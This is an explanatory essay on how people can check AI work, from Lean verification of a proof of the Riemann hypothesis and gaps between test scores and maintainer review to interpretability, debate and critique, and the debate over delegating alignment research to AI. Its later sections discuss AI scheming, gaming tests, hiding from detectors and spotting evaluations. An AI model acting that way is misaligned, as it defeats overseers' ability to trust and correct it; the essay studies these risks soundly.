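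On November 20, 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof he had found with Claude. It is about 17 million lines of Lean, a language for writing formal proofs. Hales (2026), in *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover*, describes a formal proof as one that has been checked exhaustively, usually by a computer, down to the foundations of mathematics and the basic rules of logic. At 30 seconds a line, one person would need about 70 working years to read all 17 million lines.

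The next day, *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Lean and Mathlib communities, 2026) certified that the proof was correct. Dozens of people had compiled the files without errors. Lean's kernel, which checks each step, had accepted the proof, and so had several checkers that other people had written in different programming languages. Two of those checkers come with a formal proof, based on set theory, that they cannot accept a false proof. Lean has had a bug in its own logic, so the extra checkers were a sensible precaution. *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (Rubinstein) reports a separate check, which found that the proof assumes only Lean's three standard axioms. An independent kernel also accepted all 1,484,729 definitions and intermediate results that the proof depends on.

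All this establishes that the proof proves its final statement. People still had to make sure that the statement is the Riemann hypothesis. Artificial Wasteland's *The Twenty Lines* counts about twenty lines to read, which cover the hypothesis and its generalisation to a wider family of functions. The original hypothesis takes up one of them, which in ordinary notation is roughly

if ζ(*s*) = 0, *s* is not −2, −4, −6, … and *s* ≠ 1, then Re(*s*) = ½

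The first exception is necessary because without it *s* = −2 would make the statement false. The second is there because ζ has no value at 1, but every function in Lean must have a value everywhere. Lean's version of ζ equals about −0.977 at 1. David Loeffler, who developed it with Michael Stoll, first announced a statement without this exception, and the mathematicians Kevin Buzzard and Jordan Ellenberg pointed out the problem. If the arbitrary value had been zero, the statement without the exception would have been false for a reason unrelated to prime numbers. Because the value is not zero, the exception makes no difference.

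The statement is much shorter than the proof because only the proof has to justify each step. Readers can trust the conclusion without reading the intermediate results. The kernel uses each result only for what it literally states, even if its name is misleading or its author meant something else. But readers do need to check the definitions in the final statement, because the kernel cannot compare Lean's ζ with the function Riemann meant.

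Twenty lines is therefore a slight underestimate, because a reader also has to trust the definitions behind the symbols. These belong to Mathlib, Lean's main library of mathematics, and experts had examined them long before the proof existed. Loeffler and Stoll (*Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean*, 2025) had also used their definitions to prove a classical theorem about primes, which would have been nearly impossible if the definitions were badly wrong.

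### A statement that is trivially true

Some misstatements do little harm because nobody can prove them. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a blog post for mathematicians, gives the example of a faulty version of Fermat's Last Theorem. The theorem is that *a*^*n* + *b*^*n* never equals *c*^*n* when *a*, *b* and *c* are positive whole numbers and *n* is at least 3. The faulty version lets *a*, *b* and *c* be any of Lean's natural numbers, which include zero. It is false because 0³ + 0³ = 0³, so no proof of it will compile.

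A misstatement that is too easy to prove is more dangerous. Suppose an engineer at the river authority wants a proof that the system will never try to release more water than a reservoir holds. She writes:

```
∀ level : ℕ, level - release level ≥ 0
```

Here `level` is the amount of water in the reservoir, in millions of cubic metres, and `release level` is how much the system would release at that level. She intends the line to mean that whatever the level, the amount left over is never negative. But ℕ stands for the natural numbers, which have no negatives, so Lean defines 3 − 5 as 0. The statement is true of every possible system, including one that tries to release five million cubic metres from a reservoir holding three. An AI could prove it in one line, and every checker would rightly accept the proof. She should have written:

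```
∀ level : ℕ, release level ≤ level
```

She could have caught the mistake without knowing how Lean subtracts, by asking for a proof that a system she knew was bad is safe, such as one that always releases more water than the reservoir holds. If Lean accepts the proof, something is wrong with the statement. *Lecture 6 — Auto-formalization of mathematics with Lean* points out that a statement can also be true because nothing meets its conditions. For example, any promise about all storms with negative rainfall is true because there are no such storms.

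### When the statement is long too

The Riemann hypothesis is an easy case because Mathlib already contained the definitions. According to Xena, a proposed Lean statement of the Hodge conjecture needed more than 10,000 lines of new code in November 2026. The company Axiom has produced a formal proof of the classification of finite simple groups, which lists the basic building blocks of all finite groups. The theorem's statement depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions, and the post's author had met nobody who claimed to have checked them all carefully.

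According to Xena, the proof itself is by far the strongest evidence that the classification is stated correctly. It is good evidence against some mistakes. If the definitions had left one of the groups off the list, the theorem would be false and Axiom's system could not have proved it. But the proof would not reveal a mistake that made the theorem too easy, such as a definition of "simple" that hardly any group satisfied.

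Sometimes the formal statement is a different theorem. In October 2026 OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers, and Xena counts 290 results that came with Lean code. For about 38 of these, the code does not state the paper's main theorem. One paper claims to prove a conjecture open since 1960, but the main theorem in its code is a corollary from the same paper. OpenAI never claimed that the code covered the main theorems, but a reader who saw only that a paper came with Lean code could easily have assumed it did.

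AI now writes formal proofs so quickly that reading their statements is becoming a larger share of the human work. Hales recalls that people spent about 20 working years on the formal proof of the Kepler conjecture, which concerns the densest way to stack spheres. That proof has about 500,000 lines. Anthropic's formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, announced in September 2026, has 13 million lines and took 11 days.

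### Code that passes its tests

Most software has no formal specification, so developers often rely on automated tests. METR (2026), an organisation that measures the abilities of AI systems, compared such tests with the judgement of maintainers, who decide which changes enter a program. The tests came from SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real problems from open-source projects.

Four maintainers from three projects reviewed 296 AI-written changes without knowing who or what had written them. They also reviewed 47 human-written changes that the projects had already accepted, and they would have accepted only 68% of these. After METR adjusted for this strictness, the maintainers would still have rejected about half of the AI changes that passed the tests. When both measures are scaled so that human changes score 100%, the models' pass rate on the tests was about 24 points higher than their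 acceptance rate with the maintainers.

Some of the rejected changes were badly written or ignored the project's conventions. Others broke another part of the program or did not solve the problem. According to the forum post *Are LLMs not getting better?*, the length of task that the models complete successfully half the time falls from 50 minutes to 8 minutes if success means a maintainer's approval.

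METR's *Research Update* (2025) found a larger gap in an earlier, smaller study. Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed the human-written tests in 38% of its attempts at 18 programming tasks. METR's staff examined 15 of its changes by hand, including four that had passed, and judged none ready to use. The four that had passed all included too few tests of their own, and one had a fault in its main function. The staff estimated that a person could fix each of these four in an average of 26 minutes, while the original programmers had spent an average of 1.3 hours on each task. The AI had done useful work, but less than the test results suggested.

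The newest model in the 2026 comparison, Claude Sonnet 4.5, is more than a year old, and current models may do better. The models also had only one attempt, while human programmers usually revise their work after comments. METR thinks better instructions could fix many of the problems. That seems likely for the complaints about style, which come from requirements the request left out. It seems less likely for the changes that passed the tests without solving the problem, because those tests were a poor measure of what the maintainers wanted.

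A maintainer's approval is also a stand-in for the quality of a code change. Barnett (2026), in *Who Finishes the Job?*, followed 6,774 AI-written changes that popular open-source projects had accepted, and 5,044 human-written changes from the same projects and period. The odds that an accepted change later needed a fix were 1.62 times as high for AI-written changes as for human-written ones. For example, if 10% of the human-written changes needed a fix, about 15% of the AI-written ones would.

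### Solved problems and understanding

In *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics* (2026), Terence Tao and 24 other winners of the Fields Medal, one of the highest honours in mathematics, argue that solving problems is displacing their field's real goal, conceptual understanding. Mathematicians have long used famous problems to measure progress because a solution was a sure sign of new ideas, which others would discuss and simplify until they reached textbooks. But according to the declaration, solving problems is "only a tool and proxy" for understanding, and mass-producing answers could damage the field that the problems were meant to advance.

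Solving problems could stand in for understanding because, until recently, people could solve a hard problem only by understanding it better. The Riemann hypothesis proof, released ten weeks after the declaration, shows that this has changed, since mathematicians knew the hypothesis was true before they could explain why. By November 22 Rubinstein had produced a 265-page draft guide to the proof with the help of three AI systems. The guide reduces the hypothesis to thirteen simpler claims but does not fully prove any of them, and relies on the Lean code for the rest.

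If an AI produced a reliable proof of the Riemann hypothesis that no one understood, whether it was a correct answer to the wrong question would depend on what a mathematician wanted. Many published theorems assume the hypothesis, and mathematicians could drop that assumption without reading the proof. Someone who hoped to learn why the primes behave as they do would still lack an explanation.

Proofs and Prompts' *Two responses to "A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics"* (2026) contains two criticisms of the declaration. Timothy Nguyen of Google DeepMind argues that mathematicians have always built on theorems they do not fully understand, and that formally verified AI proofs give them more to use. M. Levent Doğan agrees that understanding is the goal, but points out that universities and journals were rewarding people for producing results long before AI companies were. This is a fair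 criticism of the profession, but it also supports the medallists' point about stand-ins, because a university that counts papers will get more papers from AI whether or not anyone understands them.

### The client who does not understand the problem

Wentworth (2023), in *Why Not Just Outsource Alignment Research To An AI?*, argues that people cannot safely delegate a problem they do not understand. He begins with a comic video in which a client asks an expert for seven red lines, all perpendicular to one another, some of them in green or transparent ink. (At most two lines on a sheet of paper can be perpendicular to each other.) His argument has roughly four steps:

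1. A client who does not understand a problem may ask for the wrong thing, or for something impossible, and may misread the answer.
2. He cannot tell a real expert from a confident impostor, or choose between AI systems any better.
3. He cannot tell when the work has failed, so he cannot improve it by trial and error.
4. So however able the expert is, the client's ignorance limits what he can delegate.

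The second and third steps are too strong as general claims. People who know no medicine can choose a surgeon by her patients' survival rates, and the residents with wet cellars will notice within days that lowering the river has not helped. The argument works best where a layman cannot recognise success or failure, or where failure comes too late to correct. Wentworth thinks AI safety research is such a case.

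A review posted below the essay replies that checking an idea is easier than producing one, and that otherwise even a correct solution to a hard problem would fail to convince people. For example, nobody could have written the 17 million lines of the Riemann hypothesis proof by hand in a reasonable time, but computers checked them against the proof's statement within a day. Only people who knew both number theory and Lean could judge whether that statement was right, and Loeffler, who knew both, still needed two colleagues to notice the problem at *s* = 1. Easy checking therefore helps a client much more once somebody competent has written the specification.

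Another reply is that a capable AI can ask what the client meant. This weakens the first step considerably, because a good adviser does not just carry out a muddled request. If the authority asked for a lower river to dry out the cellars, an AI that knew the town could ask whether anyone had checked the water main. If the authority asked for full reservoirs, it could point out that the request did not mention fish. Current models can ask such questions, and Wentworth concedes that a well-meaning expert may set aside a muddled request and do what the client needs.

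But the client has to trust the AI to raise the right questions, and a system trained to win approval may learn to avoid awkward ones. The reviewer imagines an AI trained to explain its answers as helpfully as possible, and asks how a client could know the training still works on subjects where he can't test the explanations. A record of useful questions about cellars and fish would be some evidence, but it would not include the questions the AI failed to ask.

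The client also has to answer the AI's questions. Suppose the AI asks whether the authority would rather flood the orchard one year in five or ration water one year in ten. The staff cannot choose sensibly unless they know what a flood does to fruit trees and what rationing does to a town. The AI can tell them, but then they are learning about the problem, as Wentworth recommends. He expects even partial knowledge to help, so they would not have to become experts first.

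## Understanding the system or the explanation instead of the answer

An overseer who cannot judge an AI's answers might still learn how the AI works, or get an AI to explain the answers to her. Either would give the river authority's hydrologists some reason besides the AI's track record to accept releases they could not have worked out themselves.

### What a look inside a model could add

Researchers in mechanistic interpretability study the activity inside a neural network to work out what method it uses. Their clearest successes are with tiny networks that do clock arithmetic, in which 9 + 5 = 2. Such a network often memorises its training examples and only much later gets new sums right. In 2023 Neel Nanda and colleagues found that one of these networks had learned to treat numbers as angles and add them, like turning a clock hand. This method works for every pair of numbers, so they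 had a reason to expect correct answers to sums the network had never seen.

*A Mechanistic Study of Algorithmic Generalization in Diffusion Models on Modular Arithmetic* (2026) reports a similar periodic structure in a diffusion model, a type of network usually used to generate images. It also mentions that some networks do these sums by a different method, nicknamed "pizza". Two networks with the same track record can therefore reach their answers by different methods.

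In the dam example, suppose engineers found that the system estimates runoff from the rainfall, the area of the hills and the share of water that the soil absorbs. Suppose also that when they changed the internal value for absorption, the releases changed as this calculation implies. The hydrologists know that the same calculation works on burnt ground if the absorbed share is lower. They would then have some reason to trust the system after a wildfire, even though the record contains no storm on burnt ground, provided that the system's inputs include the state of the soil. If the engineers found instead that the system estimates soil wetness from the date, the hydrologists could expect errors in an unusually wet August.

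In this example, finding a sound method is less conclusive than finding an unsound one. A network may use one method on ordinary days and another in storms, so a sound method found in some conditions does not rule out an unsound one in others.

### How far interpretability has got

Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, traced computations inside the commercial model Claude 3.5 Haiku. To add 36 and 59, the model estimated the rough size of the answer along one path and worked out its last digit along another. When asked how it got 95, it instead described the school method of carrying the 1. In another example, discussed in *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model*, the model settled on a number first and then found steps that led to it. Lindsey and colleagues got satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

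Researchers disagree about how much further such work can go. According to *Media Monitor* (2026), summarising an article in MIT Technology Review, Nick Cammarata of the company Goodfire argued in a 26,000-word post that neural networks may be much easier to understand than people had assumed. One of his examples is a neuron in an old image-recognition network that responded to both cars and cats. He now thinks the neuron, which had looked like a hopeless jumble, was detecting a V shape that both have. Chris Potts of Stanford University called the post little more than a hunch. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimated that less than 0.01% of a leading model's workings are understood by anyone.

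The field also lacks an agreed test of success. Sun and Toneva (2026), in *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, point out that it has no precise notion of a valid interpretation. They take a first step by proposing a way to tell whether two interpretations are equivalent. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) argues for judging models by whether their internal computation follows the intended rule, but only on tasks that have one, such as finding a fact in a document. Many tasks people want to delegate to AI have no single correct method to compare with.

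*Mechanistic Interpretability of Deep Neural Networks* (2026) suggests rewarding a model during training for relying on the components that work in new conditions. This might make the model more robust. But the model could also learn to pass the interpretability check, as it can with other checks used in training, so an overseer would want some interpretability tests that the developers never trained on.

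### Accurate predictions plus faithful explanations

Even a perfect account of a model is an account of the model. Oh and Jin (2026), in *Reliability, Faithfulness, and the Limits of Post-hoc Explanations of Opaque Scientific Models*, write the situation as a chain:

*f* ← *h* ← *g*

Researchers test a model's reliability by comparing its predictions with what happened, and an explanation's faithfulness by comparing it with the model. Neither test examines the inner structure of the process being predicted, such as a disease, so even perfect results on both cannot show that the model works the way the process does.

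Oh and Jin illustrate this with networks that Alex DeGrave and colleagues trained to detect Covid-19 from chest X-rays. The networks did well on held-out images, but an explanation method showed that they relied partly on the markers that label the left and right sides of an image. Swapping a marker between a positive and a negative image changed the output far more than swapping a random patch of the same size. The positive and negative images had come from different sources, and the networks lost about half their performance at new hospitals. The explanation was faithful, but it presented markers and cloudy lungs in the same way, so recognizing that the markers were not signs of disease required knowledge of X-rays.

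Testing at new hospitals exposed that fault, but it might not expose every fault. Suppose that wherever researchers can collect images, sick patients lie in a slightly different position from healthy ones. A model that relies on posture will make the same predictions as one that relies on the lungs, and testing at more hospitals will not distinguish them. Testing on an image of a sick patient lying like a healthy one would, but somebody has to realise that posture might matter and arrange the test.

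Their last case is a model that gives the right output for every possible input but works differently from the disease. A scientist who assumed that the model's inner structure matched the disease's would be wrong, though her evidence would be as good as that of a colleague whose model happened to match.

This last case need not worry an overseer. If the releases were right on every possible day, the valley would stay dry however the system produced them, and Oh and Jin accept that reliability can justify belief in a prediction. The posture case does matter to her, because she wants to know what the system will do beyond its record. She needs a faithful account of the system and her own knowledge of the river to work that out. Oh and Jin consider the reply that engineers could build the right causal structure into the model from the start, and answer that the engineers would still need the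 outside knowledge, only earlier. Hydrologists have such knowledge, but on a subject that nobody understands, a mechanism found inside a model is at most a hypothesis to test. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (2026) also recommends treating it as one.

### Four ways to get help from an AI

The alternative is to have an AI help people judge a system's answers without examining how the system works. Anthropic's *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (2022), by Samuel Bowman and colleagues, introduced a way to study this before AI surpasses everyone. Researchers choose questions that specialists can answer but that neither the AI nor ordinary people can, then measure how well ordinary people answer them with the AI's help. On two sets of questions, people who chatted with an unreliable assistant did substantially better than either they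 or the assistant did alone. Researchers have since tried more structured kinds of help.

In **decomposition**, the AI breaks a question into parts that people can check. In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026) gave people the parts on which GPT-5-mini had the lowest confidence, and the model then combined the answers. On questions that had been hard for the model, this raised accuracy by 25 points for those about long texts and by 10 points for factual searches. It made no difference on three tests of spotting deception. Xu and colleagues suspect that the model had broken down the subject matter of a conversation, which did not help people see whether someone in it was lying.

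One AI can critique another's work by looking for flaws in it. *Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025) describes the results as mixed. OpenAI's CriticGPT, which looks for bugs in code, outperformed individual people, but people working with it did no better than CriticGPT alone.

In **debate**, two AIs argue for opposite answers and a human judge decides between them. The hope is that a false claim is harder to defend than to expose. Jain and colleagues conclude from earlier studies that debate helps only when the debaters know something the judge does not.

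Developers can train a model to write answers that are easy to check. In *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024) first rewarded a model only for correct answers to school mathematics problems. The model got better at the problems, but its solutions became so strange that people given 45 seconds to judge each one became slower and less accurate.

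They then added a much smaller model as a checker and trained the first model in two roles. In its "helpful" role, it was rewarded for correct solutions that the checker rated as correct, and in its "sneaky" role, for wrong solutions that the checker rated as correct. After each round, they trained a new checker on the latest solutions from both roles. Over several rounds, people became better at judging the helpful solutions. They became worse at judging the sneaky ones, whose mistakes had become subtler, although that result comes from a pilot study with design flaws. The helpful model also solved fewer problems than the one trained only to be correct, a loss of accuracy that Kirchner and colleagues call a "legibility tax".

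They define a good checking arrangement as one that is complete and sound. It is complete if the helpful model's solutions are correct and the checker accepts them, and sound if no model of the same type can get a wrong solution accepted. Their method trains the checker on deliberate attempts to fool it, but the method needs problems with known answers, and they could try only some kinds of attack.

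### Combining human and AI judgement

People and AI often make different mistakes, so an authority could also divide the work between them. Jain and colleagues tested this on 1,918 sentences written by Google's model Gemini. An AI fact-checker with a search engine correctly judged whether a sentence was accurate 87.7% of the time, compared with 80.6% for the majority verdict of several people. The researchers ran the fact-checker 50 times on each sentence and used how much its verdicts agreed as a measure of confidence. On the 280 sentences with the lowest confidence, the fact-checker was right 60.5% of the time and people 71.3%. Giving those 280 to people and the rest to the AI raised overall accuracy to 89.3%, about 30 more correct verdicts than the AI reached alone.

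They then gave separate groups different parts of the fact-checker's work. The only version that clearly improved accuracy on the difficult sentences showed people the search results and quotations the AI had found, but not its reasoning or verdict. When a larger group used this version and the researchers combined their votes, overall accuracy reached 91.3%, though some of the gain may have come from practice because the group included people from earlier rounds. Adding the reasoning and verdict helped more when the AI was right, but when it was wrong, people did worse than without help. In the debate version, people saw two full arguments for opposite verdicts and did about as well as with no help.

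Once people had more practice, the quotations no longer improved their accuracy, and a version with the AI's verdict and confidence reduced it.

Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, tried similar methods on 3,957 questions, including whether a plan was dangerous and whether a model was lying. People alone were right on 62.5% and Claude Sonnet on 65.3%, but at least one of them was right on 78.0%, so always choosing correctly between them would have beaten Claude alone by more than 12 points. Across 260 combinations of data and method, choosing between them by confidence and similar signals did slightly worse on average than always using the more accurate of the two.

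### Explanations that support wrong answers

In *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (2020), Gagan Bansal and colleagues tested whether explanations help people who are about as accurate as the AI advising them. About 100 people in each group judged whether reviews of beers or books were positive, or answered questions from a law school entrance test. Some saw only the AI's answer and its confidence, while others also saw an explanation. Explanations did not significantly improve overall accuracy on any of the three tasks. For beer reviews and law questions, explaining the AI's preferred answer made people more accurate when that answer was right and less accurate when it was wrong. Explanations written by experts were no better than the AI's own.

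Book reviews were an exception. Explanations raised accuracy on them by 5% when the AI was wrong, perhaps because most people could easily see its mistakes there.

More recent experiments separate the same two effects. The table gives the change in people's accuracy, in percentage points, when they had help.

| Study | Help | AI right | AI wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jain and colleagues | Search results and quotations | +8.0 | +2.5 (may be chance) |
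| Xu and colleagues | Two likely answers, with explanations | +17.4 | +5.3 (may be chance) |
| Shi and colleagues | Three likely answers, with reasons | +7.3 | −16.1 |
| Shi and colleagues | Subtasks, mostly already answered | +11.5 | −14.4 |

The rows are not strictly comparable, because the tasks differed and Shi and colleagues did not randomly assign people to the kinds of help. But the losses in their study are large. When shown the three likely answers, people recognised 81.2% of one set of dangerous plans, compared with 89.7% without help. On the deception questions, when the AI's top answer was wrong but another on the list was right, people who chose from the list picked the right one only 11% of the time.

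A rise in a reviewer's overall accuracy can hide a rise in the number of wrong outputs she approves. Suppose 900 of the dam system's next 1,000 releases are right and 100 are wrong. Without explanations, a hydrologist approves 80% of the right releases and 40% of the wrong ones. With explanations, she approves 95% of the right ones and 70% of the wrong ones. Her verdicts are now correct 88.5% of the time instead of 78%, but the number of wrong releases she approves has risen from 40 to 70, and their share of all approved releases from 5.3% to 7.6%.

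### Where the regress stops

The regress that Durán and Jongsma raised against transparency algorithms applies equally to written explanations, critics and debaters, since each of them also needs checking. At some point a hydrologist has to rely on a track record, or on a check that she understands herself.

The second option is sometimes easy. If an AI claims that 8,633 is the product of 89 and 97, anyone can check by multiplying them, regardless of how the AI found the numbers or whether it is honest. Claude's story about carrying the 1 was a false description of how it had added 36 and 59, but carrying the 1 is still a good way to check that the sum is 95. So a reader who can verify the argument in an explanation doesn't need the explanation to be faithful, unless she wants to use it as evidence about the system, for example to predict how the system will handle burnt ground.

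The regress is therefore harmless when the check is short enough to carry out in full and the overseer understands why a wrong answer would fail it. Lean's checking of formal proofs comes close to this, once someone has confirmed that the formal statement matches the intended claim. In the valley, an AI might explain an odd release by reporting that a landslide has blocked a stream, and the authority can send someone to check the stream.

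A 2026 proposal for training AI assistants to help overseers relies on the same difference between finding and checking. Finding a question that makes a model give dangerous advice may take millions of attempts, but a person can usually recognise the advice when they see it. Developers could reward an assistant for each such discovery. They could also reward it for describing a model's neurons in ways that correctly predict when those neurons become active, since accurate predictions are harder to fake than convincing descriptions. The proposal is least developed for faults that even experts fail to recognise, such as code that cheats its tests in ways that experienced programmers miss.

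It is also hard to check a critic's work when it finds no problems. A programmer can confirm a reported bug by running the code and seeing it fail, but if the critic reports none, how much she learns depends on its record of finding bugs. A critic that shares the first system's blind spots may miss a mistake for the same reason that the first system made it. The same difficulty arises in debate, where an unchallenged claim is well supported only if the opponent was able and willing to challenge it.

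Long arguments that no single observation can settle are the worst case, because readers tend to judge them by how plausible they sound. The authority could plant some wrong releases and compare its hydrologists' verdicts with and without the AI's help, which would give it a track record for the hydrologists and their assistant together. This test requires someone who knows which releases are wrong, and Jain and colleagues expect such tests to become harder to build as AI improves, because researchers will run out of experts whose answers are better than the AI's.

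## The dispute over handing alignment research to AI

Alignment research tries to ensure that AI systems do what people intend. Experts already disagree about which of its results are good, yet some researchers want AI to take over most of the work. When a dam authority makes a bad release of water, the effects soon show in the river, and the authority can correct the next release. But if an AI wrongly concludes that its more powerful successor is safe, people may discover the mistake only when the successor is in use and able to resist correction.

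### Why some researchers expect to defer

Carlsmith's main reason for handing alignment research to AI is speed. AI companies are automating the research that makes models more capable, and safety work could fall far behind if it still depends on people, who are slow and scarce. He would first build an AI that safely does alignment research as well as the best human experts. An aligned superintelligence could also do that research, so building the AI researcher cannot be harder than building an aligned superintelligence. Anyone who thinks people could align a superintelligence unaided should therefore think they could build the AI researcher, which could then speed up the remaining work. He considers the alternatives, such as a long global pause or running copies of human brains as software, too uncertain to count on.

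Joshua Clymer, an AI safety researcher, argued in 2025 that people would soon be unable to keep up with checking such an AI's work. He imagines AI agents that complete 10,000 research tasks a day, each worth four hours of human work. Checking each task for one minute would take 21 people working full time, and anyone who approved them all would be doing so without real scrutiny. Clymer therefore compares the AI with the people it would replace, who also leak secrets and make mistakes. By that standard, a handover can be the better choice even if it is dangerous.

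*How do we (more) safely defer to AIs?*, an essay from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, also predicts that refusing to defer will become uncompetitive. It recommends handing over to AIs that are only slightly more capable than the work requires, because they are easier to check and less likely to be deceptive. But it warns that deferring in a rush would be hugely risky and that more time would be much better, so much of the case for deference is about what to do when time is short.

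### Evidence from work that people can check

Carlsmith sorts research by how people evaluate it. Some research aims to improve a score, such as how rarely a model flatters its users. Most empirical science has no single score, but experiments settle many of its disputes. In what he calls conceptual research, such as philosophy or an overall strategy for AI safety, neither experiments nor formal proofs settle much, so people can only think and argue. (He counts the theory of relativity as empirical in this sense because it made testable predictions.)

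He would automate empirical alignment research first, since people have a good record of judging such work. The AI systems doing this research could then run many experiments on how well good behaviour carries over to work that people cannot judge. He is cautiously optimistic that building the first trustworthy AI researcher will not require major conceptual advances. But he concedes that its safety case, a structured argument that the system is safe enough to use, will be partly conceptual, because somebody has to fit the evidence together.

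In Redwood Research's version of such an experiment, researchers would train copies of a model under checkers of varying quality, then judge all the copies with a much better check. If the copies trained under poor checkers did almost as well as the rest, that would be some reason to expect good work on tasks that even the best checkers couldn't judge. Developers could also ask an AI to reproduce unpublished research, or give it a long trial. In a month, AIs working 50 times as fast as people could do about four years of human work, but people might need years to check a project of that size.

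All these tests could mislead if the AI were scheming, that is, covertly pursuing a goal of its own, because it would then have a reason to do well on them to gain people's trust. Redwood Research mostly assumes that somebody has solved this problem separately, although it considers avoiding scheming a large part of the difficulty.

### Extending trust in small steps

Clymer hopes to avoid any large jump from work people can check to work they can't. People would test an AI as well as they could. That AI would then test and train a slightly more capable successor, which would do the same for the next. Each system would face tasks only a little harder than those its predecessor had tested it on.

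One worry is that small errors will add up. Clymer compares alignment to a ball in a bowl, which rolls back to the middle after a gentle push but goes over the rim after a hard one. In a simple model of this idea, each generation of AI adds one unit of error and then removes half of the total, so the remaining error never reaches one unit. If no generation removes any error, the total after 20 generations is 20 units. The plan therefore depends on each system recognising the errors it inherits, which an inherited error of judgement might prevent. Clymer does not know whether the ball analogy holds, but he thinks trusted AIs could investigate it as well as people could.

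In an essay, Redwood Research expresses a similar hope, a "Basin of Good Deference", in which the first AIs are aligned, wise and competent enough to make their successors more so, even if they don't start out perfect. Redwood tentatively estimates that AIs with a good start would have a better than 90% chance of managing the risks, even with a lead of only about a month. No track record supports that figure, and Redwood acknowledges that a good start may be very hard to achieve.

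### Yudkowsky's challenge to Clymer

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, asked Clymer what simple principle would let people who cannot tell good alignment arguments from bad ones train an AI whose arguments they can trust. He imagined a charitable foundation that in 2020 wrongly believes advanced AI is decades away. Whenever it holds an essay contest to find its mistakes, its judges give the prize to someone who argues that AI is even less of a risk than they thought. An AI trained on those judges' verdicts would presumably learn to reassure them too. Wentworth had argued that an ignorant client cannot choose a good expert, and in Yudkowsky's example the client's mistaken judgments are also used to train the expert.

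Clymer answered with an example of small steps. Developers would train an AI to imitate Yudkowsky working on a problem for three months. Copies of that AI would build and check one that imitated him working for six months, and so on. Seven doublings would reach 32 years. Yudkowsky replied that the plan would fail at the start, because an AI able to imitate him that well would begin to reflect on itself and become dangerous. Clymer agreed that this might happen by default, and called preventing it the main problem people need to solve.

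Oliver Habryka, another participant, asked what developers would do once they detected scheming. If they trained the AI until the signs disappeared, they mostly couldn't tell whether they had removed the scheming or taught the AI to hide it. Another reader suggested discarding the AI and training a new one by a different method, using the detector only to accept or reject finished systems. This is safer than training against the detector, though a bad system could still pass by luck.

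Critics also objected that several researchers with three months each cannot always do what one researcher can do in six, because some work has to happen in sequence. Clymer conceded that his chain of imitators was only an illustration. He expected developers to train AIs mainly on tasks with checkable answers, then a little on harder tasks, with AI help in judging the results. His critics then asked why good behaviour on the checkable tasks should carry over to the others.

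Clymer replied that people can examine how an AI changes its views when it gets new evidence. He argued that if it does this as sensibly as the most reasonable people, and is not deceiving anyone, letting it think for a long time should lead to conclusions about as good as theirs. This goes some way towards meeting Yudkowsky's challenge, since a judge who is wrong about a conclusion may still recognise careful reasoning. But the foundation's judges might mistake reassuring reasoning for careful reasoning, and neither man offered evidence about how often that happens. Yudkowsky said he had not heard a plan for solving the problem, though he did not claim it was impossible to solve.

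Honesty would not be enough either, because an honest AI could still be bad at the work. One reader pointed out that a kind musician put in charge of the economy might make disastrous decisions without ever having faked kindness. Clymer agreed that developers would need separate evidence of skill.

### The "automation collapse" argument

Developers might hope to avoid judging an AI's arguments by testing its methods instead. *Automation collapse*, an essay that invites its readers to join a team at the UK's AI Security Institute, argues that they would still need a reason that people understand:

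1. An AI invents a method for training safe systems, and people test the systems that the method produces.
2. Good results are evidence of safety only if the tests would have exposed an unsafe system.
3. The results cannot establish this by themselves, so people need some other reason to believe it.
4. If they find that reason by studying the AI's method, they are checking its arguments after all.
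5. If they find it in the design of the whole arrangement, including the AI researcher, its working environment and the tests, they have in effect written a safety method of their own and let the AI fill in the details.
6. That arrangement needs the same kind of safety case as any other method that people write.

Developers might reply that their tests are imperfect but the AI has had little opportunity to exploit the flaws. They would then have to explain why that makes the tests trustworthy.

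The argument seems sound, but it only requires people to understand why an unsafe method would fail the tests, not how the AI's method works. With the formal proof of the Riemann hypothesis, people already know why Lean's kernel would reject an invalid step. They have no comparable explanation of why a dishonest superhuman AI would fail an honesty test.

The essay does not oppose automation, which could make the work much faster. It recommends checking whether a simpler arrangement with weaker AI would be enough, since that would be easier to analyse. It does not cover the case in which people trust an AI to know when it is right, which is the situation Clymer and Redwood Research want to reach. But people would base that trust largely on tests of the AI, so they would still need a reason to think those tests are enough.

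### Undetected errors without sabotage

In *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think*, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) at the UK's AI Security Institute argue that handing alignment research to AI could fail even if no AI is scheming. They consider a programme in which each AI helps to estimate the probability that its successor is not scheming. If the estimate is high enough, developers deploy the successor, which then works on the estimate for the next system. Everyone involved could act in good faith and still be confident in a wrong estimate.

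Alignment research is full of "fuzzy" tasks, which have no clear standard of success. Some are easy to judge, such as deciding whether a photograph shows a bus, but people tend to make the same mistakes on harder ones, such as deciding what an experiment on a small model implies about a much larger one. Training an AI to win approval for this harder work favours the errors that its reviewers miss. Even seemingly routine work depends on judgement, since an AI that tests a model for bad behaviour has to decide which behaviours to look for and how to interpret what it sees. This need for judgement weakens Carlsmith's hope that empirical research will be fairly easy to evaluate.

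AIs may also make mistakes that people would not think to look for. An AI might name the file for a deception test "scheming_test.py", which would reveal the test's purpose to the model taking it. That mistake is easy to fix once somebody notices it. But models can sometimes tell who wrote a text from subtle clues, and similar clues that no reviewer would check could show a model that it is being tested.

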